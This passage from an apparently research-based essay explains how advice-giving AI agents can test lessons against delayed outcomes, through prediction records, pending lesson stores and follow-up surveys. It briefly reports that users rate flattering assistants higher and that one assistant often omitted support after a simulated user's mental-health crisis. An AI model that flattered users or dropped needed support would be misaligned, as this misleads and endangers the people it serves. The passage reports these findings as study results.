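Otis and colleagues asked the Kenyan business owners about their revenue and profit. These figures were still self-reported, but they depended less on what the owners thought of the adviser. The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, while the other 318 received links to business training guides that almost nobody used. Owners answered three surveys before the assistant became available and four afterwards.

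Otis and colleagues found that the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit on average. However, owners whose businesses had been below the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the harm (p = 0.02) than for the benefit (p = 0.09), after correcting for testing several effects at once.

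The weaker and stronger businesses had asked for and received much the same help. Among owners who used the assistant, those in the weaker group received an average of 22 pieces of advice and those in the stronger group received 27, on similar subjects. In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues trained a classifier on the owners' questions, and it distinguished the groups no better than chance.

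Weaker and stronger businesses differed in the advice they carried out. Among weaker businesses without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Access made no significant difference to this share among stronger businesses. Their owners were more likely to describe changes suited to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts. Price cuts and advertising cost money straight away and pay off only if they bring in enough extra sales.

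A single lesson can also help some clients and harm others. Suppose "ask for a different role before resigning" raises job satisfaction by 12 points for clients whose employer has other openings, and lowers it by 12 points for clients whose manager treats the request as disloyal. If the agent sees equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero. If it deleted the lesson for that reason, half its clients would lose the benefit.

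It is better to add the condition to the lesson, but the agent first has to find the right condition. If it tests twenty irrelevant client characteristics at the usual 5% level, it should expect one of them to look important by chance. Otis and colleagues limited this risk by naming three characteristics in advance: earlier business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a detectable difference, and it still did after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.03). Before it sees any clients' outcomes, an agent could likewise write down which clients it expects a lesson to help.

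Even a randomised trial left it uncertain why the weaker businesses did worse. In an early draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that the owners of these businesses did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks. They later attributed the result instead to differences in which advice the owners chose and carried out, though the performance results hardly changed between versions. The researchers had randomised access to the assistant, so they could measure its effect, but they had not randomised which suggestions the owners tried.

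If the later explanation is right, a lesson about helping clients choose among suggestions may be more useful than another suggestion. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help with this.

### Clients who would have recovered anyway

A client's report of improvement is weak evidence that advice helped if clients also improve without it. In Kenya, average monthly profit rose 37% among owners with the assistant, from 19,010 to 25,987 shillings. It also rose 28% in the control group, the owners with the unused guides, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings. Without that group, the whole 37% increase would seem to be due to the assistant.

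Those businesses may have grown because of the season, rising prices or their owners' increasing experience. Clients can also appear to improve without any such trend, because people often ask for advice when things are unusually bad. An unusually low score will probably be followed by one closer to normal, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose the careers agent asks clients to rate their working lives from 0 to 100. A typical client usually answers 55 but first comes to the agent after a bad month and answers 40. Without any advice, the client would answer 50 some months later. If the advice has no effect, the client reports 50 and the agent records a gain of 10. If the advice lowers the score by 3 points, the client reports 47 and the agent still records a gain of 7. The advice has helped this client only if the later score is above 50.

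More generally, let m be the client's usual score, x the score on arrival, and r the share of the gap between them that remains at the follow-up. Without advice, the expected later score is m + r(x − m), so the expected gain is (1 − r)(m − x). In the example, r is one third, so the expected gain is ⅔ × 15 = 10 points. A client with the same usual score who arrives at 25 can expect to gain 20 points without help. A useless lesson reserved for clients in crisis, who arrive at 25, will therefore look twice as good as an equally useless one for clients who arrive at 40. If a client arrives at 70 after an exceptionally good year and asks how to win a promotion, the expected later score is 60, so a harmless lesson will look damaging.

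The agent seldom knows m or r. It can record each client's score on arrival and, among clients with similar scores, compare those it advised using the lesson with those it advised without it. The two groups may still differ in other ways unless the agent withholds the lesson at random.

Different starting points can mislead even in a randomised trial if the groups are small. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, gave 81 people one of three versions of a diet chatbot for seven weeks. The full version included counselling from a language model. People who used it moved two to seven times as far towards their calorie, carbohydrate and sodium targets as people with the basic version, but they had also started further away. Their average calorie intake was 26.7% off target in the first week and 23.4% in the last, compared with 22.0% and 21.3% in the basic group. The researchers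 found no significant difference between these two groups in weekly changes on any of the six dietary measures. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't test for it.

Repeated use can also change what clients think of an adviser. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. For some of them, the AI could draw on personal information. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. If an agent started using a new lesson on the third day and compared ratings before and after, it could mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of the lesson.

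### Good advice and bad luck

A client can follow good advice carefully and still end up worse off. Suppose, for a certain kind of client, asking for a different role turns out well 80% of the time, while resigning at once turns out well 50% of the time. If we can't tell beforehand which clients will be lucky, asking for a different role is the better advice for all of them, but about 20 out of every 100 who follow it will report a bad result.

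Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. It misleads most when there are few cases. If the agent compares one client who asked first with one who resigned, asking first will look better with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, resigning will look better with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the two will tie otherwise. With 25 similar clients of each kind, the chance that resigning looks better falls to about 1%.

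But an agent that writes a lesson after every case doesn't wait for 25 cases. Suppose a client asks for a different role and the employer dismisses them. A model given the transcript and this outcome will probably find fault with the advice, and may write the lesson "Do not tell an employer that you are unhappy." The client may make the same mistake and judge the advice by how things ended, so it's safer to ask them what happened than whether the advice was good.

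One precaution is to have a model assess the advice using only what the agent knew when it gave it, and to store that assessment before the outcome arrives. Song and colleagues similarly hid the correct answers from the model that wrote their agent's lessons. This keeps one unlucky outcome from discrediting sound reasoning, but it can't reveal that the agent was wrong about the odds, so the agent should also record its forecast. If it expected asking first to work for 80% of such clients, and only 50 of the next 100 report that it did, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

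## Holding a lesson as pending until outcomes arrive

An agent can check its lessons against forecasts, as it does with its advice. A pending lesson is one the agent has stored but doesn't yet trust, because the outcomes that would test it haven't arrived. The agent may still use a pending lesson in the case at hand or in a few later ones, since each use affects only one case, while trusting the lesson would affect every later case that resembles the first.

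A store that keeps use and trust apart works roughly like this:

1. After a case, the agent writes a lesson and stores it as pending, with a note of the case it came from.
2. When the lesson applies to a later case, the agent writes down what it expects to happen before it acts.
3. The record stays open until the outcome arrives or its due date passes.
4. A program compares the outcome with the prediction and marks the result as support, counterevidence or unresolved.
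5. Once enough separate cases support the lesson and few contradict it, the program promotes it to trusted. Later counterevidence can reverse the promotion.

### What to write down at decision time

When a two-year contract ends, the bracket negotiator can't reliably reconstruct what it expected on the day it signed. It needs a record like this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Lesson and version | Lesson 14, version 2: "Offer a two-year term in exchange for a lower unit price" |
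| Situation | Repeat order from supplier A; steel prices rising |
| Other lessons used | Lessons 3 and 9 |
| Predicted effect | Price at least 3% below the one-year quote; at least 95% of deliveries on time |
| Counts against it | A smaller discount, or more than 5% of deliveries late |
| Settles nothing | The client drops the product in the first year |
| Due | Price at signing; deliveries after 24 months |

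The record should include the lesson's version because agents rewrite their lessons. If the negotiator changes lesson 14 after six months to include a cap on price rises, the contracts it has already signed still test the old wording. The record differs from the deal records that Kong and colleagues keep mainly by adding the prediction and the conditions for rejecting it. If an agent can re-run a case, it can test a lesson that way instead of waiting. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system that stores each rule it accepts along with the tests it used to try to refute the rule.

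The agent uses the due date to decide when to stop treating a lack of feedback as "not yet". *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores facts about a user and waits to see whether they are needed in a later conversation. The signal for each fact starts at zero and changes to one when the fact proves useful. A fact that stays at zero may be useless, or it may not have been needed yet. A bracket contract that has produced no complaints after five months is just as ambiguous.

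Deciding in advance what would make a test inconclusive also helps. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief in the form "when condition C holds, action A produces observable result Y". Before a planned test, it fixes what would support the belief and what would refute it. If C never held, or nobody could observe Y clearly, the test is inconclusive and counts neither for nor against the belief.

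### Why the prediction has to come first

An agent that chooses its measure after seeing the outcome can usually find support for a lesson. Suppose it could judge a contract by price, punctuality, defects, payment terms or renewal, and each has a 30% chance of turning out well for reasons unrelated to the lesson. If these are independent, the chance that at least one turns out well is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, compared with 30% for a single measure named beforehand.

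A lesson written after the outcome can also reflect luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

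Those figures are averages over 11 models. Bad luck clearly carried over in six of them, while the Claude and GPT models showed much smaller effects or none. The effect was also larger when the record didn't specify whether failures were independent, in which case a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault in the tool. When Nakayashiki told the lesson writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, the rate fell to 7.5%. A prediction stored in advance doesn't depend on the writer's restraint, because the writer can no longer change it.

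Writing predictions does not make an agent better at its work. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents designed programs that find patterns in DNA by repeating a cycle of hypothesis, numerical prediction, code and test. Seven of ten versions of this loop failed to beat repeated independent attempts by the same model, and the full procedure did worse than those attempts while costing seven to eight times as much. But a benchmark scored every program promptly, so the agents got reliable feedback whether or not they made a prediction. When outcomes are slow to arrive, a prediction serves the narrower purpose of settling what will count as evidence.

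### How StepLearn separates use from trust

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, the most complete published version of a pending state. StepLearn keeps lessons in three places. Runtime memory holds lessons from the current episode (one attempt at one task), and the system empties it when the episode ends. Candidate memory holds lessons awaiting evidence, which the acting model can't see. Verified memory holds lessons the acting model may retrieve in any later episode.

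After an informative step, such as an error or a change of page, a small auxiliary model may propose a lesson. The lesson consists of a condition, a policy, and observable signs that would support or contradict the predicted effect. One copy goes into runtime memory, where it can guide the next action, and another goes into candidate memory.

Later episodes test the candidate lesson while the agent does its normal work. After the acting model chooses an action, the system finds the candidates that fit the situation and the type of action, and freezes their predictions before the action runs. Fixed rules then compare the result with each prediction. An episode that helped create or refine a lesson can't test it. Any other episode can contribute at most one conclusive verdict per lesson, which prevents a single lucky episode from being counted repeatedly.

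Let n be the number of episodes with a conclusive verdict and n⁺ the number that support the lesson. StepLearn promotes the lesson if n⁺ ≥ m and n⁺ ≥ ρn, with m = 2 and ρ = 0.67. Two supporting verdicts out of two are enough, as are three out of four, but two out of three are not, because ⅔ is slightly less than 0.67. The system can reject a candidate with at least two contrary verdicts and more contrary than supporting ones.

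A prediction stays unresolved while feedback is missing, and unresolved predictions don't count for or against the lesson. A reward of zero partway through an episode doesn't count as failure. When the episode ends, success can resolve an open prediction in the lesson's favour, but failure counts against the lesson only if the system also detected that the agent was looping.

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 website tasks from WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, and on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, where the agent moves and handles objects through text commands. The agent attempted each task five times. EvoTest, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, revises the agent's configuration between episodes.

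| Acting model | Benchmark | No learning | EvoTest | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | WebArena-Lite | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena-Lite | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | ALFWorld | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

The whole system works well, but these results don't isolate the value of waiting, because none of the versions with parts removed let untested candidates straight into later episodes. The results did show that promotion shouldn't be final. Without the checks that retire or demote unhelpful lessons, success fell by 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points. In one ALFWorld run it dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth.

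A supporting verdict is also limited evidence that a lesson helps. The system matches a candidate lesson to an action by type, such as a click, without checking whether the agent did what the lesson advises. Because the system doesn't show the candidate to the acting model, the verdict reflects whether the predicted effect occurs, not whether showing the lesson would improve results. Zhao and colleagues leave that causal test to future work. One of their recorded lessons advises clicking the "My Account" link to reach the account page, and predicts that the web address will change and the agent will make progress. The system later verified this lesson, but a working link almost always changes the address, so that part of the prediction was unlikely to fail.

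### The same rule on slow cases

A StepLearn episode lasts at most 25 or 50 actions, and the system tries to settle its open predictions when the episode ends. The bracket negotiator would have to keep its predictions open for two years, through dozens of other negotiations. Keeping them open is mostly bookkeeping, but deciding what should count as support is harder.

Suppose the negotiator counts every successful deal as support, and 70% of deals succeed whatever it does. A useless lesson then passes on its first two independent outcomes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one of those two deals fails, the lesson can still pass with three successes out of four, which raises the total to 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.49 ≈ 0.70. A useful lesson that lifts the success rate to 80% passes on its first two outcomes with probability 0.64, not much higher than the useless lesson's 0.49. If half of all candidates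 are useful, two straight successes, which take two years to observe, raise the probability that a lesson is useful from 50% to only 57%.

Collecting more outcomes doesn't fix the rule, because the ordinary success rate of 70% is already above the required 67%. Requiring a longer run of successes doesn't help much either. Requiring nine in a row would cut the useless lesson's chance of passing to 4%, but the useful lesson would pass only 13% of the time.

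StepLearn reasonably leaves most kinds of failed episode unresolved, since an agent can fail a task for many reasons unrelated to a given lesson. But if the negotiator counted every successful deal and left every failed one unresolved, nothing would ever count against a lesson, and every useless lesson would pass at its second success. The agent should use the same standard for calling good and bad outcomes unresolved.

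A specific predicted effect is a much better test of a lesson than overall success. For example, the lesson "Ask about delivery dates before discussing price" might come with the prediction that the supplier will bring the first delivery forward by at least a week. Suppose suppliers make this concession in 15% of negotiations anyway, and a working lesson raises that to 60%.

| | Judged by overall success | Judged by the delivery concession |
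|---|---|---|
| Useless lesson passes on first two outcomes | 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.15² ≈ 0.02 |
| Useful lesson passes on first two outcomes | 0.80² = 0.64 | 0.60² = 0.36 |
| Share of those passing that are useful, if half of all candidates are | 57% | 94% |

The concession is informative because it seldom happens without the lesson. A fixed ρ is the wrong standard because it ignores how often each outcome would happen anyway. Over a hundred outcomes, a useless lesson judged by overall success would have about 70 successes and meet the 67% requirement, while a lesson that quadruples the rate of concessions would have about 60 concessions and miss it. The agent should instead compare each rate with the rate it expects without the lesson, so the record should include an estimate of that expected rate.

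The negotiator also learns on the day of the deal whether it won the concession. That doesn't show that the client ended up better off, since the supplier may recover the cost through the price or miss the earlier date. The negotiator should therefore record an early prediction and a final one separately. The careers agent can do the same. It can test its lesson early by predicting that the client will discuss a different role with their manager within six weeks, but the more important prediction is that the client will be more satisfied in a year.

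All these probabilities assume independent outcomes. If two contracts with the same supplier always succeed or fail together, a useless lesson passes with probability 0.70 instead of 0.49. EvoBelief guards against this by requiring support from several episodes, tests and "bindings" (the particular things a rule was applied to). Five contracts with one supplier would be five episodes but only one binding, so they wouldn't justify a lesson about suppliers in general. EvoBelief also doesn't count a success as new support for a rule if the success came from using that rule. A negotiating agent can't be that strict, because it can test a lesson about what to say only by saying it.

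### Degrees of belief instead of a gate

A store could avoid the yes-or-no decision by keeping a degree of belief in each lesson. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for conclusions about an agent's surroundings. If a software service times out, the system may store both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests for now", each with its own score. The agent sees all the retrieved candidates with their scores, so an early wrong guess doesn't eliminate the alternatives. The bracket negotiator could likewise keep both "the longer term won the discount" and "the supplier was short of orders".

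A new conclusion starts with a score p between 0.7 and 0.9. When another observation supports it with strength Δ, the score becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), capped at 0.99. This formula, called noisy-OR, treats each observation as a separate chance of establishing the conclusion. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the score drops to 0.25.

On ALFWorld, the system succeeded in 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory. When Liao and colleagues kept only the most likely conclusion, the success rate fell to 28.7%. When they kept all the candidates but hid the scores, the success rate was 51.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the alternatives rather than from their scores.

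These scores would cause problems when outcomes arrive slowly, because a lesson with no outcomes behind it would start at 0.7 or higher. The score also depends on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a lesson starts at 0.7, each supporting observation has strength 0.7, and the lesson receives one supporting outcome and one contrary outcome. If the supporting outcome arrives first, the score rises to 0.91 and then falls to 0.25. If the contrary outcome arrives first, the score falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.775. Short contracts finish before long ones, so for the negotiator this order would be largely accidental. Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so conclusions scored at 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time.

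### Letting later work supply the evidence

Some claims don't need to wait. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, sort claims by whether the log of the original task already establishes them. Their system, RIKA, would immediately admit "This supplier quotes delivery times in working days" if the supplier had said so in a message. It would hold "Suppliers give better prices for longer terms" as pending, because that claim goes beyond one conversation.

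After each batch of tasks, usually five, RIKA searches the new logs for evidence about its stored claims. It adds supporting evidence to each claim's count and subtracts opposing evidence. A pending claim becomes available to the agent when its count reaches three, and becomes unavailable again if the count falls below three. Unlike StepLearn, RIKA counts the original case as the first unit of support.

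Huang and Ma also measured the harm done by untested entries by removing one entry at a time from memories that four existing systems had built, then re-running later tasks. Depending on the system and the type of task, about 12% to 33% of entries significantly lowered performance. They then compared ways of admitting claims within RIKA. On a series of database questions, 22.1% of entries were harmful when RIKA admitted everything immediately, 5.9% when it delayed everything, and 3.7% when it sorted claims first. The task scores were 0.225, 0.265 and 0.281 respectively, and they followed the same order in the two other series tested. Unlike StepLearn's results, this comparison isolates the value of waiting.

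Two of RIKA's settings would fail on bracket contracts. If each successful deal counted as support and each failed one as opposition, a useless lesson's count would rise by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per deal on average. Starting from one, it would reach three after about five more deals. RIKA also forgets a claim whose count stays too low for three batches in a row. With a contract every two weeks, this rule would delete a new lesson after about twenty weeks, long before any two-year contract had ended. Slow lessons need an expiry rule, which must run from the due date.

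### The cost of waiting and the cost of early trust

Let p be the probability that a pending lesson is sound, g the gain per case from using it if it is sound, and h the loss per case from using it if it isn't. Using the lesson is better on average when pg > (1 − p)h, which means p > h/(g + h). Ji and colleagues derive a similar threshold for deciding whether to store a fact.

Suppose a sound lesson about two-year terms saves 2% of a contract's value, while a bad one loses 6% through late deliveries. The agent should then use the lesson freely only if it is more than 75% sure the lesson is sound. It signs about fifty contracts before the first one expires. Over that period, holding back a sound lesson would lose the client savings worth one contract (50 × 2%), while trusting a bad one would lose the client the value of three (50 × 6%).

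Trusting a lesson early makes most sense when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. When Zhao and colleagues stopped StepLearn from using new lessons within the same episode, its success rate on WebArena-Lite fell by 3.1 percentage points with one model and 6.6 with the other. A negotiating agent can likewise try a new way of asking about delivery with its current supplier and drop it if the supplier reacts badly. Caution can also keep a lesson pending indefinitely, because an agent that never uses the lesson may learn nothing about it. Ji and colleagues study a similar setting, in which the system never learns whether a fact it skipped would have been useful.

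Agents also write many lessons that don't deserve trust. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, point out that five agents repeating a claim may all have copied one outdated note. They tested GovMem, which checks whether repeated observations are independent and sends doubtful cases to a person. Of 120 candidate memories from real logs, a simpler filter promoted 105, and 37.1% of those were mistakes. GovMem promoted 31, of which 3.2% were mistakes, but it sent 69% of the candidates to reviewers and directly promoted only 45% of the good ones. Sending every candidate with dependent evidence to a reviewer gave almost the same error rate (3.3%), promoted 88% of the good ones and needed less review. Reviewers can catch copied or overstated claims, but they can't see a contract's outcome any sooner than the agent can.

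RIKA's comparison also supports caution, since admitting every lesson early did worse than delaying every lesson. But the delay in that comparison lasted a few more batches of short tasks. When outcomes take two years to arrive, the case for using lessons early may be stronger, at least for lessons that can't do much damage.

The negotiator can use a pending lesson in only five of the fifty contracts, so that a bad lesson loses 30% of one contract's value instead of the value of three. Five tests of a specific effect can reveal a good deal about the lesson, even though five overall successes would reveal little. To test the delivery lesson, the negotiator could require concessions in at least three of the five negotiations. The lesson would meet that requirement about 3% of the time if it were useless and about 68% of the time if it were useful.

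## Asking afterwards what happened

A prediction stored on the day of a deal is useful only if the agent later finds out what happened. It can read records that people keep for other reasons, or it can ask the client.

The bracket negotiator can rely mostly on records. The delivery log shows which shipments came late, and the invoices show what the client paid, including surcharges the supplier added after signing. Renewals and disputes are harder to interpret. A client may renew a poor contract because changing suppliers is a nuisance, and a client who rarely complains may not dispute one. The careers agent has hardly any records, so it has to ask what happened.

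### Remembering to ask

An agent usually starts work when somebody sends it a message, but nobody sends one to say that a follow-up is due. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. Language models are worse at this than at recalling a fact on request. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them with conversations in which, for example, a user puts a cello in a taxi's trunk and much later mentions having arrived. When asked directly about such facts, leading models answered almost perfectly, even in very long conversations. Without being asked, GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 73% of short conversations and 51% of longer ones.

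GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave the reminder in 98% of the short conversations. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed quiet only 44% of the time. A careers agent that did the same would keep asking clients about meetings they had already described.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested agents over a simulated week of 80 steps, with 81 tasks to carry out at the right moment. The score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the due tasks the agent did, FP the tasks it did when they weren't due, and FN the due tasks it missed. The best of eight set-ups let the agent switch on a periodic reminder to check for news. Eight models then averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. The results that matter for follow-ups are that no set-up averaged more than 50% on tasks the agent had learned of on an earlier day, or more than 16.7% on tasks whose cue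 appeared only if the agent looked somewhere such as an inbox. More frequent reminders didn't solve the problem, because automatic ones every 30 minutes more than doubled the number of unwarranted actions.

Later systems do better by storing each intention as a separate record. In Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, the record holds a trigger, an action and a status, which is pending, done or cancelled. At each step, the system does the following:

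1. It adds any new intentions it finds in the latest text.
2. It revises old ones, by changing the trigger, replacing the action or cancelling the intention.
3. It selects the pending intentions that might now be due.
4. It checks any inbox or portal that those intentions depend on.
5. It acts on the intentions whose triggers have occurred, and marks them done.

With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% on the same simulated week, compared with 67.7% without it. It missed none of the tasks from earlier days with the store and 57% of them without it, though the week contains only seven such tasks. Six ordinary memory systems, which retrieve notes that resemble the current situation, all scored lower than the model did with no store. Resemblance doesn't reliably show which tasks are due, since a message about steel prices may resemble the bracket contract without making its follow-up due.

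*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each pending intention to the messages that support it and has the agent choose between acting, looking for more information and waiting. The system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.52 to 0.76, but that version also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which a real agent wouldn't have. Without that feedback, GPT-4o's score still rose from 0.48 to 0.70.

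The system retires a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, but Bei and colleagues point out that taking the action doesn't verify that the user's goal has been met. A follow-up question may go unanswered, so the careers agent's record needs another status, "asked", with a date for a reminder.

These tests cover one week, but the bracket contract lasts two years. The longer wait may hardly matter for fixed dates, since an ordinary scheduling program can wake the agent 24 months after signing. The model's judgment is needed when circumstances change, such as when a client drops the product early, or when a careers client has just lost their job and shouldn't get a cheerful survey.

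Remembering a client's history doesn't ensure that an assistant will follow it up. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, ran 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 real people. In most of them, the simulated user had a mental-health crisis halfway through 60 sessions with an assistant whose memory held dated facts and summaries. If the user didn't bring the crisis up again, the assistant often left out support that clinicians expected. It did so in 83% of the relevant sessions for anxiety, 61% for self-harm and 59% for suicidal thoughts. These rates cover every kind of omission, but failing to follow up was among the most common. Only about 2% of sessions contained advice or behaviour that the clinicians' guide classed as unproductive, so a check of only what the assistant wrote would have missed most of the problem. The study tested one assistant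 with simulated users, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### What to ask

A year after suggesting that a client ask for a different role, the careers agent could send five questions:

- Did you ask for a different role? If not, what did you do instead?
- Roughly when was that?
- What else has changed since we talked, at work or at home?
- What would you have done if we hadn't talked?
- From 0 to 100, how satisfied are you with your working life?

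Asking what the client did separates clients who tested the lesson from those who didn't. The agent needs the date because a promotion that came before the request can't be a result of it. By asking what else changed, the agent may learn of a new manager or a reorganisation, which it can then look for in its other cases.

The client's answer about what they would have done is a guess, made after they know how things turned out, so the agent should use it only as a check on the plan it recorded before giving advice. To get the satisfaction score, the agent should repeat word for word the question the client answered on arrival, so that it can compare the two answers.

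None of the questions is about whether the advice was good, because clients tend to rate agreeable advisers higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, people were less satisfied with an objective assistant (3.76 out of 5) than with the unmodified one (4.41) or with two versions designed to flatter them. Ratings also depend on the client's personality, as *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) found that more agreeable people give conversational agents higher ratings. Comparing each client's later score with their earlier one removes some of that difference.

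The agent itself can probably ask what happened. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew that their interviewer was an AI and still rated it as polite, clear and impartial. This shows that people tolerate being interviewed by an AI, but not that they answer accurately.

### Why the answers may be wrong

Clients tend to overstate how closely they followed advice. Desborough, Butters and colleagues (2008), in *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice*, note that questionnaires about taking medicine tend to overestimate how well patients follow instructions, although patients who admit to lapses are nearly always telling the truth. This is probably partly because patients forget missed doses. If career advice is similar, "I never asked my manager" is more reliable than "I asked, as you suggested". The agent can reduce forgetting by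 asking after six weeks what the client did, and waiting until the end of the year to ask only about the outcome.

Politeness towards the adviser is a separate problem, and the evidence on it is mixed. Desborough and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to patients who had started a new medicine, and randomly assigned each to return it to either their own medical practice or an independent researcher. Of those replying to their practice, 4% reported changing their doses, compared with 13% of those replying to the researcher. The practice group was also more likely to mention difficulties using the medicine (35% versus 21%), perhaps as an excuse. But satisfaction and the share of patients who reported following their instructions fully were about the same in both groups. The differences appeared only in secondary measures, so they could be due to chance.

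In *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025) expected women to rate their care more highly when interviewed inside a health facility than when phoned later. They found no significant difference in either Nairobi (70.2% versus 69.3%) or Lusaka (56.8% versus 57.5%). But *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* cites studies in which endoscopy patients gave better scores on site than by post.

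People may not be polite to software. In 1994, Clifford Nass and his team reported that people rated a computer tutor more highly when the same computer asked for the rating (5.6) than when an identical one in another room did (4.5), but each group had only about ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may survive with newer technology. A chatbot that has discussed someone's career with them is much more like a person than a desktop computer. The careers agent could test for politeness by randomly choosing whether each follow-up comes from itself or from a separate survey service. If clients admit to ignoring the advice more often when the service asks, politeness is affecting the answers.

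Finally, a question can change the behaviour it asks about. "Have you spoken to your manager yet?" is also a reminder to do so. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people about their intentions shifted their later behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* reports that asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the exercise they reported two months later by 12%, and that asking people how much they drank lowered their drinking a year later by 18%.

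The true effect may be smaller. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* cites another analysis, which found an effect of 0.09 and signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared two reviews that had reached different conclusions and judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

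Even a small reminder effect from follow-up questions could mislead an agent that sends them only when it has used a new lesson. The agent should send the same questions on the same dates whether or not it used the lesson. The effect should then largely cancel out when the agent compares the two groups, unless the reminder works better with one kind of advice than another.

### When most clients don't answer

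Suppose the careers agent writes to 200 clients whose outcomes are due. Eighty answer, and 56 of them report success. That is a 70% success rate among those who answered, but the outcomes of the other 120 are unknown. If all of them failed, the true rate is 56/200 = 28%. If all of them succeeded, it is (56 + 120)/200 = 88%. In general, if a share r of clients answers and a share s of those report success, the true rate lies between rs and rs + (1 − r). The width of this range is the share of clients who didn't answer.

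The ordinary margin of error for 80 answers, about 10 points either side of 70%, doesn't account for this problem. It covers only chance variation in a random sample, and these 80 people chose to answer.

Comparing two groups increases the uncertainty. Suppose those 200 clients had all received the lesson and 200 others had not, and that 80 of the others answered, with 48 reporting success. Among those who answered, the lesson appears to add 10 points (70% versus 60%). But the true success rate in the second group could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, so the clients who received the lesson could have done up to 56 points worse or 64 points better.

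Clients who don't reply may have had different outcomes from those who do. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, a review, reports that non-response made patients' evaluations of hospital care look better than they should, and that some evidence links non-response to how ill people were. Similarly, a careers client who lost their job after following the agent's advice may not want to write back. But one who is happy in a new role may have stopped reading the agent's messages, so non-response could make the advice look better or worse than it was.

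Reminders narrow the range. If one brings in 40 more answers, of which 22 are successes, the agent has 78 successes from 120 answers, and the true rate must lie between 39% and 79%. Only 55% of the late answers are successes, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the clients who are still silent have done worse than those who answered early.

Following up with a random subsample can narrow the range with much less effort than reminding everybody. Suppose the agent draws 30 of the 120 silent clients at random and arranges for someone to phone each of them several times. If 27 answer and 12 of those report success, then between 12 and 15 of the 30 succeeded, or 40% to 50%. Applying those rates to all 120 silent clients gives an overall success rate between (56 + 48)/200 = 52% and (56 + 60)/200 = 58%. Sampling error adds about 9 points at each end, so a reasonable range is 43% to 67%. Phoning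 30 clients has narrowed the range from 60 points to 24 and shown that the original 70% was probably too high. The draw has to be random, because phoning the 30 easiest people to reach would reveal little about the others.

Records also narrow the original range, by half a percentage point for each silent client whose outcome they establish, so 60 such clients would halve it. The bracket negotiator may have no gap if its client logs every delivery.

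How wide the range is in practice depends on the service. The AI Security Institute's advice trial lost so few participants that silence would leave a range of only 5 points, but Luettgau and colleagues had recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Other follow-ups have lost far more people:

| Follow-up | Effort | Share who answered |
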